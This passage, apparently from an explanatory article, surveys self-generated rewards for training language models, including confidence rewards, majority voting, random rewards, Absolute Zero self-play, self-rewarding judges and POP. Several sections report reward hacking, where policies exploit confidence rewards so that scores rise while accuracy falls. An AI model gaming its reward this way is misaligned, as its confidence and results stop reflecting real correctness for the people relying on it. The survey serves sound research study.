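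Other measures of confidence can make responses too short or too long. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls as the response gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response scores 0.35 and a hundred-token response scores 0.00003, so the policy learns to write short responses. Rewarding low average entropy, where entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, encourages longer responses because the policy can lower the average by repeating predictable text. Training runs by He and colleagues showed both patterns. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated more slowly.

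*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that Intuitor's self-certainty can keep rising while its accuracy falls. In one example, mean self-certainty rose from 93.7 at the best checkpoint to 101.6 at the last. At the last checkpoint, the model checked its work repeatedly and still got the answer wrong.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes did at least as well as training on the correct answers. Then the reward kept climbing while accuracy fell, as happens when learned reward models are overoptimised. They tuned four training settings for each of five intrinsic rewards, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. The most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

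Another experiment tested what the policy was learning by training it on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. The policy's most likely answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only three problems. On the other 22, training increased the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

With 32 or 128 training problems, training stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more the policy learned to exploit the reward. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the policy only locally. Voting is therefore safer for adapting a model to a small test set than for training it at scale.

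The oddest of these experiments used 32 problems on which the original majority answer was almost always wrong. The policy converged on wrong answers, yet its scores on two other mathematics benchmarks rose. A benchmark score can therefore improve even if the policy learned nothing true from the labels about the problems it trained on.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

The random-reward experiment mentioned earlier was part of a larger comparison. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on five rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500.

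| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's original majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Majority voting beat deliberately wrong labels by only 3 points, so most of its gain here is weak evidence of the quality of the votes. On the newer AIME 2025, the rewards not based on correct answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

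Training here seems to have amplified the model's existing habit of writing Python code while reasoning, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training on wrong or random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this increase to GRPO's limit on the size of each update, which can favour common behaviours even if the rewards carry no information.

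*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) finds that this explanation is incomplete. Two checkpoints of the OLMo-2 model gave different results after training on identical responses with identical random rewards. Memorised test questions, the other explanation, may also contribute. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests random rewards, inverted rewards (1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one) and rewards for matching a wrong majority. Gupta and Joshi report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark free of memorised problems. They consider the question open because the experiments differ in their prompts, models and update limits.

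Some of the gains may not come from better reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards, and found that most had understated how well the models did before training. In several cases the trained model scored below the original model when that was tested properly. Two papers discussed here show the size of the problem. *TTRL* gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B a starting score of 46.7% on MATH-500, while *Absolute Zero*, the subject of the next part, gives it 64.2% with different sampling settings. The 17.5-point difference is nearly half of the gain that *TTRL* reports for this model.

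Results also depend on the model family. When Shao and colleagues ran test-time reinforcement learning on ten models, it worked consistently on Qwen models but often brought no gain on others, though Zuo and colleagues reported gains on Llama and Mistral models. Tests of self-generated rewards should therefore cover several model families.

### Self-play with a program as referee

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the questions as well as the answers from the training data. One model both sets programming tasks and solves them. In each task, it has to predict a program's output, find an input that would make a program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

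The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, before penalties for bad formatting. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 if the solver gets a task right in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 if the solver gets it right in six. The model thus learns to set tasks that are hard but possible.

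This training raised the average accuracy of a coding version of Qwen2.5-7B from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained less: its overall average rose from 16.0% to 19.2%. The Llama model also sometimes produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning enough to call for safety training.

The "zero" means that people write none of the training examples. A Python interpreter runs every proposed program and supplies the correct output, so the reward comes from outside the model and a wrong answer gets none, however confident the model is. This protects the method from the runaway majority in the earlier table. It also limits the method to tasks that a program can check, which rules out judging which of two condolence letters is kinder.

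### A model that grades its own responses

For open-ended requests, a model can act as its own judge. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* with Llama 2 70B. The model wrote four responses to each prompt and graded each from 0 to 5, adding a point for each of five qualities such as relevance and clarity. The researchers averaged three gradings of each response, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The new model then graded the responses in the next round.

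The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% before the first round of DPO to 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. Its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that the training mainly helped it make better use of its existing knowledge.

The method changes who makes the comparisons but keeps the Bradley-Terry loss. The model first learned from 3,200 examples written by people and from 1,630 sample gradings, which the researchers kept only if the gradings agreed with human rankings. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports that the sample gradings helped but weren't strictly necessary.

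*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version, in which a response's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Training then shifts the model towards responses that it already assigns a high probability, much as the confidence rewards do.

### Reference answers without a checker

RLPR and VeriFree, two methods from 2025, are sometimes grouped with these because they also work without a checker, but both need a reference answer for every question. The policy writes its reasoning, and the reward depends on the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. If one line of reasoning gives that answer a probability of 60% and another gives it 5%, the first gets a higher reward. Because the reward is tied to the reference answer, becoming more confident in a wrong answer lowers it. The approach suits questions whose answers a program can't easily match,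 if someone has written a good reference answer.

Ordinary text can replace the reference answer. In RLP, a method described by He and colleagues, a model reasons before predicting the next word of a document and receives a reward based on how much the reasoning improved the prediction. If reasoning raises the probability of the actual next word from 20% to 40%, the gain in log-probability is 0.69. This rewards the model for predicting what people wrote, which may differ from what they would want an assistant to write.

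### Self-written rubrics and borrowed text

In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) extend self-play to health advice, creative writing and general instructions. Their method, POP, gives a model a document, such as a medical article or a book summary. The model uses the document to write a question and a reference answer, then answers the question up to 32 times without the document. With the document in view again, it writes a rubric of up to five criteria and grades the answers. The best and worst answers form a pair for DPO.

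| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | After POP | Instruction-tuned version | After POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (500 questions) | 26.7 | 29.6 | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 42.3 | 44.3 | 59.8 | 62.6 |
| ArenaHard | 12.3 | 16.2 | 50.1 | 53.8 |

The gains are modest but consistent, and further pretraining on the same documents did worse on all three benchmarks. The documents supply subjects to ask about and facts to check answers against. For example, an article on diabetes can show that an answer names the wrong drug, but it gives much less evidence about whether a frightened patient would rather have the prognosis first or last.

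To measure how much the documents helped with grading, the researchers used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. It rated POP's top-ranked answer at least as good as the bottom-ranked one 85% of the time when POP's model wrote its rubric with the document, and 82% of the time without it. Most of the grading standard therefore came from what POP's model had already learned. Agreement across the full range of answers was much weaker, with a rank correlation of only 0.34, so POP depends on choosing the highest- and lowest-ranked answers.

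### Can reasoning supply values?

In mathematics, careful reasoning can often catch a mistaken argument because it contradicts another argument or fails a calculation. Questions of value often lack such a test. Suppose someone sends an assistant their first novel and asks whether to keep working on it. The assistant can reason that blunt criticism might save the writer a wasted year, but might also make them give up writing. It can't determine from those two possibilities alone whether saving the year is worth the risk of discouraging the writer.

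Two groups of users may agree on all the facts, yet one wants bluntness and the other wants tact. A model that reasons from those facts alone gives both groups the same answer, so it disappoints at least one of them. More reasoning can't fix this, for the same reason that more votes can't fix a wrong majority. The model can work out what a standard implies, but it still needs evidence of which standard people hold.

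The model may already have plenty of information about human preferences, because pretraining text is full of book reviews, advice columns, complaints and apologies in which people show what they value and how much. On this view, preference training mostly selects which of these attitudes the model adopts, and a model that judges its own answers could make much of that selection without new human comparisons. POP's 82% agreement without the document supports this, especially since it comes from a base model. The improving win rates of Yuan and colleagues' model also support it, although human rankings had helped to shape that model's judgement.

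However, both results rely mainly on AI judges, and two models can make the same mistake where people wouldn't. How well a model judges its own answers also depends on its ability. In C2's experiments, the weaker judge became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written itself.

Training on self-reward may also fail to preserve what a model has learned about people's values. Suppose 60% of people want bluntness and 40% want tact, and a model has learned those proportions from its pretraining text. Three rounds of the voting update with β at 1 would raise the probability of the blunt answer from 60% to 97%, leaving the tactful answer at 3%.

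Text also contains many incompatible standards, so somebody has to choose among them. In these experiments, the researchers made that choice in their prompts. Yuan and colleagues, for example, instructed the model to give a point to answers clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective. A few such sentences can replace thousands of comparisons if the model already understands the standard they describe, but a human still decides what counts as a good answer.
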